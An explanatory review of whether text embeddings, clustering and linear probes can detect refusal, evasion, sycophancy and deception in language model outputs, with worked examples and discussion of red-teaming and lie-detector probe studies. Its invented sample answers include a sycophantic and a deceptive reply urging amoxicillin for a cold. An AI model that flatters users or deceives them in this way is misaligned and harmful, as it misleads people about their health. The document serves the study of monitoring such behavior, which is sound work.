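# Text embeddings and safety-relevant behavior in language model outputs

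## What text embeddings are and how they are used to sort model outputs

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an embedder computes from a piece of text. The list has the same length whether the text is one sentence or a page. The embedder is trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a query without repeating its words, and analysts use them to sort large collections of text into groups. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that most users choose a ready-made embedder and treat it as a general-purpose tool.

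Language models produce far more text than anyone can read, so researchers who study their behavior embed thousands of outputs, use an algorithm to group the vectors, and read a few texts from each group. They hope some groups will correspond to behaviors that matter for safety.

### Four behaviors and one medical question

Four safety-relevant behaviors recur in this subject. In a refusal, the model declines the request. An evasive answer appears to respond but leaves out what the user asked for. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user because of what they think or want, when accuracy or good judgment calls for a different answer. A deceptive answer is meant to create a belief that the model itself represents as false.

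Suppose a user who has had a cold for three days asks whether to take amoxicillin left over from last winter, and is sure it will clear the cold. The table gives an invented output for each behavior, with a plain, correct answer for comparison.

| Kind of answer | Invented output |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "No. A virus causes a cold, and amoxicillin acts only on bacteria." |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't advise you on taking amoxicillin for a cold." |
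| Evasive answer | "Amoxicillin is a penicillin antibiotic. It comes as capsules or a liquid, and people with a cold should rest and drink plenty." |
| Sycophantic answer | "You know your own body, and amoxicillin is a smart choice for this cold. Go ahead." |
| Deceptive answer | "Yes. Amoxicillin shortens a cold by about two days." |

Someone sorting these five outputs by subject would put them all in one folder, but someone auditing the system would want each in its own. A system that was mistaken about the pharmacology could also write the deceptive answer word for word, and the same text always gets the same vector. No method that uses only the text of that answer can determine whether it is a lie or a mistake.

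### From a text to a vector

An embedder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network gives each token a vector and revises it layer by layer based on other tokens, so "cold" in a sentence about viruses gets a different vector from "cold" in a weather report. The vectors from the last layer are called token states. The refusal in the table has roughly twenty token states, which the embedder turns into a single vector in a step called pooling.

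Mean pooling averages the states, position by position. For n token states x₁ to xₙ, the embedding is

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

First-token pooling suits models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, which place a special marker at the start of every text. The embedder keeps the marker's state and drops the rest. Many newer embedders are built from chat-style language models, which process text from left to right. Only the final token can draw on the whole text, so the embedder keeps that token's state instead. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a current family of this kind from Alibaba. The embedder appends an end-of-text marker and uses its last-layer state as the embedding, a vector of 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers depending on model size.

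Pooling discards information, and the method affects which information is lost. According to *NV-Embed* (2024), averaging may dilute a text's key phrases, while last-token pooling may rely too heavily on how the text ends. If the twenty-token refusal is followed by 380 tokens of general information about colds, the refusal supplies 5% of the states in the average. That figure probably understates its influence, since the later states can also carry some trace of the refusal, but a short, decisive sentence could still get lost in a long output.

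Pooling alone does not make a good embedding. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared embedding similarity with human ratings of how alike two sentences are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, BERT's averaged states scored 55 and its first-token state scored 29. Averaging older, fixed word vectors, which ignore context, scored 61. A BERT-based embedder reached 75 only after further training on pairs of sentences. Which texts get similar embeddings therefore depends heavily on the pairs used in training.

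### Comparing and grouping vectors

The usual score for how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the vectors' lengths multiplied together. For the toy embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3), the products add up to 6 and each vector has length √10, so the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. Vectors that point the same way score 1 however long they are, and vectors at right angles score 0.

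Nearest-neighbor search ranks stored texts by how similar their vectors are to a query vector and returns the closest ones. If the stored texts sit at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line and the query lands at 3, a search for the two closest texts returns the one at 2 and then the one at 1. Much of the appeal of embeddings is their speed. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that a network reading two sentences at a time would need nearly 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time, to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. With embeddings, the same search took about five seconds.

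K-means sorts vectors into a number of groups, k, that the analyst picks in advance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k set to 2, the four texts at 1, 2, 9 and 10 end up as {1, 2} and {9, 10}. K-means assigns every text to a group, even an outlier. If a fifth text is added at 40, k-means puts it in a group by itself and the other four together in the second group.

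HDBSCAN, the most common density-based method in this literature, finds regions where texts are close together and labels the texts outside them as noise. The analyst sets a minimum group size instead of the number of groups. On the same five texts, a density method can return {1, 2} and {9, 10} and label the text at 40 as noise. This is convenient, but it can be a problem for safety work because a rare behavior may end up in the noise.

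Unlike both clustering methods, a linear probe needs labels. It is a classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum to a threshold. The embedder stays fixed. For example, four texts might have the embeddings (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), where the second number is 1 for refusals and 0 for answers. K-means with two groups will typically split these texts by the first number because it varies far more. A probe trained on the refusal labels can ignore the first number and separate the refusals perfectly.

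When labels exist, researchers can also ask how well a set of clusters matches them. The standard score is V-measure, which combines two quantities. Homogeneity, h, is high when each cluster holds texts of only one class. Completeness, c, is high when all texts of a class land in the same cluster. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark of semantic understanding, writes them out as follows, where H is entropy (a measure of how mixed a set is), C stands for the true classes and K for the clusters:

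h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Suppose an algorithm clusters two refusals and two answers, putting both refusals and one answer in one cluster and the remaining answer in another. Homogeneity is 0.31, completeness is 0.38 and V-measure is 0.34. A perfect split would score 1 on all three measures. In the four-text example above, clusters based on the first number score 0 against the refusal labels, even though a probe identifies the refusals without error.

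*MTEB* (2022), the most widely used test suite for embedders, tests clustering by running k-means with k equal to the number of labels and reporting V-measure. *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024) points out that these labels are topical categories, such as the scientific field of a paper or the newsgroup of a post. A high clustering score therefore shows that an embedder can recover topics, but gives no direct evidence that it can separate refusals or flattery from other outputs.

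### What researchers do with the vectors

An early and much-cited example comes from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. About 18,000 questions, 3.7% of the total, drew offensive replies. To understand why, they averaged the word vectors in each of these questions and grouped the resulting vectors into 100 clusters with k-means. One cluster held questions like what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or faced no consequences, and another held questions about embarrassing moments.

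The clusters were useful because they suggested, for instance, that the chatbot needed more examples of a speaker rejecting a bad premise. But Perez and colleagues had already used a classifier to find the offensive replies. They used embeddings to group the questions that caused those replies, not to tell offensive replies from harmless ones.

Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) mapped whole conversations in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The Anthropic team collected 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers. They averaged each transcript's token states from the 48th layer of a large language model, a middle-to-late layer, and reduced the vectors to two dimensions for plotting. They annotated the map by hand and found thematic clusters, including one of 916 attempts to obtain personal information and a small one about animal abuse. The paper also notes that some of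 the tested models avoided harm by being evasive, but the clusters it describes are kinds of attack and do not include evasiveness.

Others have repeated this with off-the-shelf tools. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) ran the same Anthropic transcripts through a general-purpose sentence embedder and HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 150, so a behavior that appeared in fewer than 150 transcripts could not form its own cluster. For *STAR* (2024), researchers embedded dialogues from several red-teaming efforts in one space and divided them into twenty clusters, few enough for people to inspect. Because clustering groups dialogues without explaining what they have in common, two reviewers independently named each cluster, and a third joined them when they disagreed.

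More recent work tries to find categories of failure. Parupudi (2025), in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took a model's step-by-step solutions to 1,000 school mathematics problems, embedded every sentence, clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN and had another model name the clusters. The paper calls the clusters "reasoning modes," and some have very different success rates. But some of the names, such as "Calculating total cost of items" and "Calculating current ages and differences," read more like types of exercise than ways of reasoning.

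Embeddings are also used to filter data. Zhang and colleagues generated about 150 million text pairs with a language model for use as training data. To select a high-quality subset, they kept sampled pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which left about 12 million. This rule takes little compute and works at scale, but it selects pairs only by the similarity that the embedding model measures.

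The same goes for measures of variety. A red team that finds a thousand failures wants to know how many of them are distinct. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measures the variety of machine-written attacks as the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between all pairs that pursue the same harmful goal, and counts two attacks as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.95. If an attacker switches from flattery to threats but keeps the same subject, the measured variety rises only as much as the switch moves the vectors.

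### When a behavior leaves no cluster

If a behavior does not affect the vectors, it will not appear as a category when outputs are clustered. An analyst who clusters a month of medical conversations may find a group about antibiotics and colds, read five harmless answers from it, and move on. The list of clusters would look the same even if a fifth of the answers in that group flattered the user into taking the wrong drug.

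One problem with ordinary embeddings is that they fix which texts count as similar before anyone has chosen how to group them. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) gives the example of a news article about a business deal in Japan. The article belongs with business news when grouping by topic and with news from Japan when grouping by country, but an embedder that takes no instruction gives it the same vector in both cases.

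Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *ProbeLLM*, a system that searches for a model's weaknesses and groups what it finds. They warn that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to cluster by topic and mix up distinct kinds of error. Their system therefore has a language model describe each error, then embeds the description together with the problem.

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) found that the same test questions yielded different lists of weaknesses depending on what the vectors recorded. He clustered 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed, once by an embedding of each question's text and once by a vector recording which of 18 models passed or failed it. The text embeddings left 45% of the questions as noise, and only 40% of the clusters included questions from more than one benchmark. With the pass/fail vectors, noise fell to 20%, and 81% of the clusters crossed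 benchmarks.

The comparison is suggestive but has several limitations. Saban works for Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, so he filled them in with each model's average. He also clustered test questions rather than model outputs, and most of the failures were wrong answers, not flattery or deceit.

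## Three meanings of "capturing" a behavior

Researchers use "capture" to mean three different things, and which meaning matters depends on what an analyst wants to do with the embeddings. For example, embeddings may encode flattery even if clustering them doesn't produce a group of flattering answers.

A behavior is readable if a linear probe trained on labeled outputs can recognize it in new ones. It is dominant if, without any labels, the embeddings cluster by it or a text's nearest neighbors tend to share it. It is searchable if an analyst can embed a written description of the behavior, such as "an answer that flatters the user," and find that the closest texts have it.

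| Sense | What the analyst supplies | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Labeled examples | Probe accuracy on new texts |
| Dominant | Nothing, except labels to check the result | V-measure, or how often nearest neighbors share a label |
| Searchable | A written description | Share of the top results that fit the description |

A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is missing. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the property from those vectors.

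### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a collection of outputs covers two topics, colds and taxes, and half the outputs on each topic are refusals. The embedding has two axes. An output sits at +1 or −1 on the first axis depending on its topic, and at +0.2 or −0.2 on the second depending on whether it is a refusal. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then shifts every output on both axes.

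K-means with two groups favors the split with the least spread inside the groups, so here it splits the texts by topic, much as it split the four texts in the earlier example by their first number. The average squared spread within groups is 0.2², or 0.04, when the split is by topic and each group contains both behaviors, compared with 1 when the split is by behavior and each group contains both topics. Noise adds 0.02 in either case.

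A linear probe with its threshold at 0 on the second axis makes a mistake only when noise pushes a text more than 0.2, or two standard deviations, in the wrong direction. That happens to about 2.3% of texts, so the probe is right about 97.7% of the time even though the behavior is not dominant in the embedding.

Cosine similarity also fails to separate refusals from answers. Without noise, a refusal about colds is at (1, 0.2) and an answer about colds is at (1, −0.2), and their similarity is 0.92. Two refusals on different topics have a similarity of −0.92. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) gives the general form as z = (u, εa), where u is the content, a is some other attribute and ε is a small number. We can fully recover a from the vector, but u determines nearly all of the cosine.

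Search results depend on the embedding of the description. If the embedding of "a refusal" is (0, 1), ranking texts by similarity puts nearly all the refusals first, even though the behavior is not dominant. But if the analyst writes "a refusal to give medical advice," the embedding might be (0.5, 0.2). Its dot products with the four kinds of text are 0.54 for refusals about colds, 0.46 for answers about colds, −0.46 for refusals about taxes and −0.54 for answers about taxes. Every answer about colds then ranks above every refusal about taxes.

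Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of axes, which makes distances even less informative about behavior. Suppose 100 axes carry noise of the same size. Two texts on the same topic with opposite behaviors are 0.4 apart on the behavior axis, which adds 0.16 to their squared distance. Noise adds about 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. As a result, a refusal about colds is closer to another refusal about colds than to an answer about colds only about two times in three. A single distance is therefore weak evidence of whether two texts share a behavior. A probe can still reach 97.7% accuracy if it has enough labeled texts to find the behavior axis.

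### When one sense holds without the others

The gap between readable and dominant also shows up in real models. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models play 30 hand-written personas in 15-turn conversations. Before each reply, they recorded the model's hidden state (one of the vectors it computes internally) at the last token. They then tried to identify the persona from these states, using either a linear probe or a vote among the nearest neighbors by cosine similarity.

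They scored both methods by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Linear probe | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.57 |

When the team used the probe's labels to pick ten useful directions and compared texts only along those, the neighbor scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14. Using the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds without labels, gave slightly lower scores than using the full vectors. So an analyst without labels can't fix the problem by compressing the vectors in the usual way.

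Sun, Lu and colleagues found almost no gap for the sentiment of single sentences, where using labels to pick directions gave little or no benefit. A property can apparently be nearly the dominant difference among texts in one collection but be obscured by other differences in another. This evidence is indirect, because hidden states reflect the whole conversation and an embedding of one reply reflects only its text. But *Lend Me Your Eyes* found that text embeddings can behave the same way for the location of news stories.

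A behavior can also be dominant without being linearly readable. Two-cluster k-means always divides the space with a flat boundary, so a linear probe can copy any split it produces, but with three clusters a probe may not be able to. For example, if short answers are at −1 on a line, refusals at 0 and long answers at +1, k-means with three clusters isolates the refusals exactly, but no single threshold separates them from the answers.

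Search can succeed when both other tests fail. If a dozen textbook refusals are closest to the description and hundreds of indirect ones are scattered among the answers, the top ten results will all be refusals, but a probe or a clustering algorithm would still miss most of the refusals in the dataset.

Ordinary embedders often have the reverse problem, where a description fails to retrieve its own examples. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) studies searches in which the query is more abstract than the text it describes. A user who searches for "an architect designing a building," for example, wants a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing Fallingwater. General-purpose embedders tend to return sentences that resemble the description instead, such as one about how architects work with clients.

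The team ran 201 such descriptions against about 9.5 million Wikipedia sentences and asked crowdworkers which of the top five results fit. Four existing embedders averaged between 1.6 and 2.2 fitting results, while one that Ravfogel and colleagues had trained on pairs of sentences and descriptions averaged 3.9. Their queries describe what happens in a sentence, not how a chatbot behaves, so this too is related evidence. The same confusion does appear with model outputs. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for output from a model stuck in a loop and got a text about loops.

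### What more clusters do

In the worked example, asking k-means for four groups instead of two would separate refusals from answers within each topic. This can help, but it divides the refusals by topic instead of putting them all in one group.

Suppose there are 20 topics, all far apart, and half the outputs on each topic are refusals. With k set to 20, k-means finds the topics. With k set to 40, it may split each topic into refusals and other outputs, producing one cluster of refusals about colds, another about taxes and 18 more like them. Every cluster then contains a single behavior, so homogeneity is 1. But the refusals are spread over 20 clusters, so completeness is only 0.19 and V-measure is 0.32. Someone still has to read the clusters to notice that 20 of them consist of refusals.

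In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found this kind of nesting in hidden states. They gave language models movie reviews, each paired with a positive or negative verdict, and used k-means to divide the resulting vectors into two groups. The groups matched the reviews' sentiment well. When they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, the groups followed the added word instead, and agreement with sentiment dropped to chance (50%).

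The same thing happened with a more natural addition, a sentence giving the opinion of a character named Alice. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the vectors, they found two large groups for Alice's opinion, each still divided into subgroups by the actual sentiment.

Expecting twenty neat pairs of clusters is optimistic, because texts about colds also differ in the drug discussed, the patient's age and the length of the answer. If any of these moves the vectors more than refusal does, k-means will use the extra clusters to separate subtopics or lengths. Rare behaviors are even harder to separate. In the worked example, a behavior found in half the texts contributes 0.04 to the spread within a topic, but one found in 5% of them contributes only 0.0076. This is less than the noise on a single axis, so separating the rarer behavior would do little to reduce the spread that k-means minimizes.

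*ISBC* (2026) computes sixteen yes/no features from the Qwen embeddings of 127,600 documents and measures how much of the variation in each feature remains inside k-means clusters. On average, 58% remained with 32 clusters and 49% with 256. The embeddings contained the features, since the features were computed from them, but eight times as many clusters captured only a little more of the variation. These features weren't safety behaviors, but a tone or habit that cuts across subjects would be hard to capture for the same reason.

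There is a theoretical reason to expect embeddings to group texts mainly by topic. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which each document mixes several topics and its embedding averages the vectors of its words. In that setting, nearby embeddings belong to documents with similar topic mixtures, k-means recovers the topic structure, and differences in wording that are unrelated to the topics do not change the distances. Modern embedders are more complicated, and their clusters can also follow unintended properties. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the aim was to sort invoices into accounting categories, but one set of clusters largely followed the vendor and another only separated long vectors from short ones.

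### How to test the claim fairly

Suppose someone reports that a probe on embeddings separates refusals from answers with 95% accuracy. To test this claim fairly, a researcher could use 200 requests on different topics, each with one refusal and one answer of similar length. They would train the probe on 150 topics, test it on the other 50, and compare its score with those of a classifier that uses only word counts and a language-model judge. Leaving out any of these controls can make an embedding look useful when it isn't.

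**Topic-matched pairs.** Most requests that models refuse are about dangerous subjects. If the refusals in a sample are about weapons and the answers are about recipes, a probe that detects only the subject will score close to 100%. A clustering algorithm will also score well, and the analyst will report a high V-measure for refusals when the algorithm has only separated weapons from recipes. A topic-matched pair, meaning a refusal and an answer on the same subject, removes this shortcut.

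**Held-out topics.** A probe can also learn cues that are specific to one topic. For example, refusals about colds tend to mention a doctor, and refusals about taxes tend to mention an accountant. A probe that has learned these cues will do well on new texts about colds and taxes but fail on texts about explosives.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the drop can be. Probes trained on hidden states to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones were more than 98% accurate on unseen requests from the same datasets, but caught between 0 and 43% of harmful requests in two new collections. The probes classified requests rather than outputs, but nothing about the method would prevent the same problem with outputs.

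Testing on new topics from the same dataset may not be enough, either. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five sycophancy datasets and tested each on the others. The datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within a group but poorly between groups. This suggests that "sycophancy" may cover more than one property. The main results come from a small model with 3 billion parameters, and the sycophancy test sets had at most 40 examples.

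A lexical baseline, a classifier that only counts words, shows how much of the result needs an embedding. Wang and colleagues trained one on single words and short word sequences, and it scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%. To find out what their probes had learned, they replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. After they rephrased the requests to remove the telltale structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

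A strong lexical baseline doesn't prove that the embedding is flawed, since "I'm sorry, but I can't" is a good sign of a refusal and the embedding should respond to it. But if word counts do equally well, the result gives no reason to think that the embedding would detect a refusal in unusual words.

**Random labels.** A probe with thousands of weights can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, which it can only solve by memorizing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting score, called selectivity, as

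selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For model outputs, a researcher could give each topic a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels too. If the probe scores 95% on refusals and 90% on the random labels, with the same topics in training and testing, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the embeddings capture refusal. *Excess Separability* recommends using both random labels and the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences, since the two controls detect different mistakes.

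**Length and template.** Sycophantic answers are often longer than plain ones because praise adds words. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports a weak overall correlation of 0.18 between length and sycophancy score across 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.55 when users claimed authority. It was negative when users sought personal validation, where the most flattering answers were somewhat shorter. A probe that measures only length could therefore appear to detect sycophancy on one kind of prompt and do worse than chance on another.

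Templates cause a similar problem, because researchers often get examples of a behavior by telling a model to produce it, which leaves traces of the instruction in the data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from a model acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same model acting as, for example, a flat-earther. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) was enough to predict which answers were false. Most existing lie-detection probes did well on this data. When the team put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually ranked a lie as more truthful than a true answer.

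Part of the explanation seems to be that the probes detect obedience to instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. A new probe, trained on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, scored 0.98 both with separate prompts and with a shared one. The team still expects other confounders. An embedding of the output alone doesn't include the system prompt, but a flat-earther's way of talking can still hint at the instructions the model was given.

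The comparison texts also need to include harmless examples that resemble the behavior. Sun, Huang and colleagues tested existing deception probes on honest texts containing sarcasm or recited falsehoods, and the probes often flagged these texts as deceptive.

Researchers need some way to tell whether the behavior is visible in the text, such as a **language-model judge**. Suppose they prompt a model to flatter, then label all its outputs sycophantic, even though half contain no flattery. An embedding may still separate these outputs from ordinary ones because the prompt changed their formatting. A judge would reveal which labels are wrong. If the judge can identify the behavior but it can't be detected from the embedding, the embedder has lost information that was in the text. If neither method detects the behavior, the text may not contain it.

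Judges make mistakes too, and *The Granularity Gap* leaves open whether its judges scored answers higher just for being longer. When the judge supplies the labels, as in the search tests by Jiang and colleagues, it can't also serve as an independent competitor, because it would be graded against its own decisions. People also need to check a sample of those decisions.

### When a readable property is enough

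One could object that dominance hardly matters, because if a probe can detect flattery with 97.7% accuracy, an auditor can run it on every output and ignore the clusters. Running the probe takes almost no compute once the embeddings exist.

A readable property is enough for a known behavior with good labels. For example, a company that has a few thousand labeled refusals and wants to count next month's refusals can use a probe, as long as it has passed a fair test on new topics. The refusals don't also need to form neat clusters.

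But researchers often use clustering because they don't know what they are looking for. A probe can't help in that case. As *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) puts it, "without labels, the method is blind." The directions that improved the neighbor scores for Sun, Lu and colleagues also came from labels. An embedding may contain many readable properties, but the vectors don't indicate which ones an auditor should care about.

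Search falls in between, because it needs a description but no labels. An analyst who suspects that a model flatters people about their medical choices can search with a description of the behavior, or have a language model write a few hundred examples and train a probe on them. Both options make labels less of an obstacle, but someone still has to think of the behavior first.

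## How training decides which texts count as similar

An embedder's training largely determines whether flattery is readable, dominant or searchable in its embeddings. Most developers use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. By choosing the pairs, developers also choose which differences between texts shrink or grow in the embeddings.

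### The contrastive loss

Each training example starts with a text called the anchor, such as a search query. The positive is a text that should end up close to the anchor, and the negatives are texts that should end up further away. Most negatives are texts that belong to other anchors in the same batch, because using them takes no extra work.

The loss is a number that is high when negatives are too close to the anchor, and training adjusts the embedder to lower it. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, uses a common version:

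L = −log( exp(s(A, P) / τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D) / τ) )

Here A is the anchor, P is the positive and s is cosine similarity. The sum Σ runs over every candidate D (the positive and all the negatives). The exponential function, exp, turns each similarity into a weight, so the fraction is the positive's share of the total weight. If that share is 100%, its natural logarithm is 0, so the loss is 0.

The temperature τ controls how much small gaps in similarity matter. At 0.05, the value Adeola used, a text whose cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than another's gets about 1.5 times the weight, and one whose similarity is 0.6 higher gets about 163,000 times.

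Suppose the anchor is a question about taking amoxicillin for a cold, and the positive is a plain answer with a cosine of 0.8. The batch also contains 1,000 texts on other subjects, each with a cosine of 0.2. The positive's weight is exp(16), or about 8.9 million, while the negatives' weights are about 55 each, or 55,000 in total. The positive therefore has 99.4% of the weight, and the loss is about 0.006. The embedder has almost nothing more to learn from this example, although it has never had to distinguish a plain answer from a flattering one.

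Adding the sycophantic answer as a negative, with a cosine of 0.78, introduces a weight of about 6 million. This cuts the positive's share to 60% and raises the loss to about 0.52. The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the weight. The sycophantic answer has 40%, and the thousand off-topic texts have 0.4% between them, so nearly all of the push separates flattery from a plain answer.

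A hard negative is a text that resembles the anchor or positive but that training should push away from the anchor. Without negatives that share the anchor's topic but differ in behavior, the loss does almost nothing to make an embedder represent behavior, because topic is enough to identify the positive.

Even with a hard negative, training soon does little more to push the sycophantic answer away from the question. Once their similarity has dropped to 0.6, the loss is only about 0.024. The answer remains much closer to the question than any off-topic text is, so texts could still cluster by topic.

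### Where training pairs come from

The positive pairs matter as much as the negatives, because training makes an embedder insensitive to whatever differs between the two texts in a positive pair. The table gives an invented example for each of three common sources of these pairs.

| Source | Positive pair | Differences the embedder learns to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries and passages | "amoxicillin for a cold" and a paragraph about antibiotics and viruses | Length, format, tone and often the position taken |
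| Paraphrases | "Amoxicillin won't cure a cold" and "Amoxicillin is no remedy for colds" | Choice and order of words |
| Entailment pairs, where one sentence follows from another | "A nurse gave the coughing man two capsules" and "A nurse gave a man capsules" | Details that the second sentence leaves out |

Search data dominates large-scale training, according to Sun and colleagues in *Position*. Much of it comes from collections such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which match questions with relevant passages. Relevance depends little on stance, so a passage that recommends amoxicillin for colds and one that warns against it may both count as relevant to the same query. Training then pulls both toward the query, and so toward each other.

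Some developers also create pairs without labels. One method, SimCSE, embeds the same text twice while randomly switching off parts of the network, and treats the two results as a positive pair. This makes the embedding more stable, but because the two texts are identical, the embedder can't learn anything about intent from the pair.

### Do training data and benchmarks reward surface meaning?

Sun and colleagues argue that embedders miss implied meaning because of how developers train and test them. The usual training pairs reward shared words, literal equivalence and relevance to a query, and so do the usual benchmarks. An embedder can therefore rank highly without capturing a speaker's stance or what a sentence implies. Developers optimize for the benchmarks, so they have little reason to change the training data.

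The claim about training data is based on a review of the kinds of datasets in use, without a count of the pairs in them. One exception is entailment datasets, which also include contradictory pairs. The texts in these pairs are often about the same subject and could serve as hard negatives. Sun and colleagues consider the signal in entailment datasets shallow because many entailment pairs differ only in vocabulary or grammar.

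The developers of MPNet, a widely used embedder, fine-tuned it on about a billion sentence pairs, including entailment data. Yet when Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real" in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, MPNet gave "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81 and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" only 0.78.

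To see whether different data would help, Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. A hedged version adds uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school." They discarded versions that differed too much from the original wording, then fine-tuned MPNet with the hedged sentences as positives and the negated ones as hard negatives. The similarity between the "real" and "hoax" sentences fell to 0.39, while the similarity for the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

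NevIR is a search test in which each item has two contrasting queries and two documents. An embedder must rank the documents correctly for both queries to get an item right, so random guessing scores 25%. MPNet scored 8.1%, probably because it tended to rank the same document first for both queries. A fine-tuned version of MPNet scored 40.6%.

The choice of hard negatives seems to explain most of this gain. Training on the team's varied negations without the hedged sentences still gave a score of 35.7%, while training on the hedged sentences with an older dataset's simpler negatives gave only 9.8%. The older negatives mostly add "not" to the verb, so even training on data about the right property may help little if the examples are too uniform.

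The same experiment bears on the claim about benchmarks, because fine-tuning lowered the average MTEB score from 58.8 to 57.1. Clustering fell from 43.7 to 36.9 and retrieval from 43.1 to 35.8. A developer choosing by the average, or by either of these tasks, would keep the original model, which fails to distinguish a claim from its denial.

The criticism that MTEB rewards only surface meaning applies more to its clustering and retrieval tasks than to the whole suite. Classification scores rose from 65.1 to 69.7, with large gains on sentiment datasets.

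Training on hard negatives doesn't have to lower general benchmark scores. *Negative Matters* (2025) describes training on synthetic negatives with several degrees of similarity, moving from coarse distinctions to fine ones, and reports better MTEB results than other ways of generating negatives. This result is encouraging for search and clustering by topic, but it isn't evidence about safety-relevant behavior.

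The language models behind many recent embedders have already learned a great deal about tone and intent before contrastive training. A contrastive loss that gives no reason to learn a behavior doesn't necessarily erase what the model has already learned. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that training data "ultimately determines what embedding models can learn," if they mean only the data for contrastive training. They describe their own pilot results as uneven rather than a complete failure. Their argument explains why behavior is rarely dominant in embeddings better than it predicts whether a probe can detect it.

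They also consider the objection that embeddings need only capture surface meaning because a language model can do the interpretation. They reply that embeddings often determine which texts the language model receives. For example, flattery that clustering fails to separate may never reach a judge.

### Training on changed facts

Adeola tested whether an embedder could learn to give facts more weight than wording. He built FOF-Bench, a set of 83,263 text triplets from sources including Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and short stories. Each triplet contains an original text and two versions written by a language model. One version keeps the facts but changes the style, and the other is a near-copy with one fact changed. One original describes particles moving outside a magnesium surface. Its near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium," while the restyled version keeps "magnesium" but is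 much wordier.

He fine-tuned a small embedder with 80 million parameters, using the rewrite as the positive and the altered copy as a hard negative. He then tested it on 8,327 held-out triplets.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of original and rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Mean similarity of original and altered copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Triplets in which the rewrite is closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

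Before fine-tuning, the altered copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.58% of triplets. Fine-tuning shifted the gap in the rewrite's favor in 98.5% of triplets, but the altered copy was still closer in about 71%. The rewrites have a higher average similarity to the originals after fine-tuning only because the gaps are larger in triplets where the rewrite is closer than in those where the altered copy is closer.

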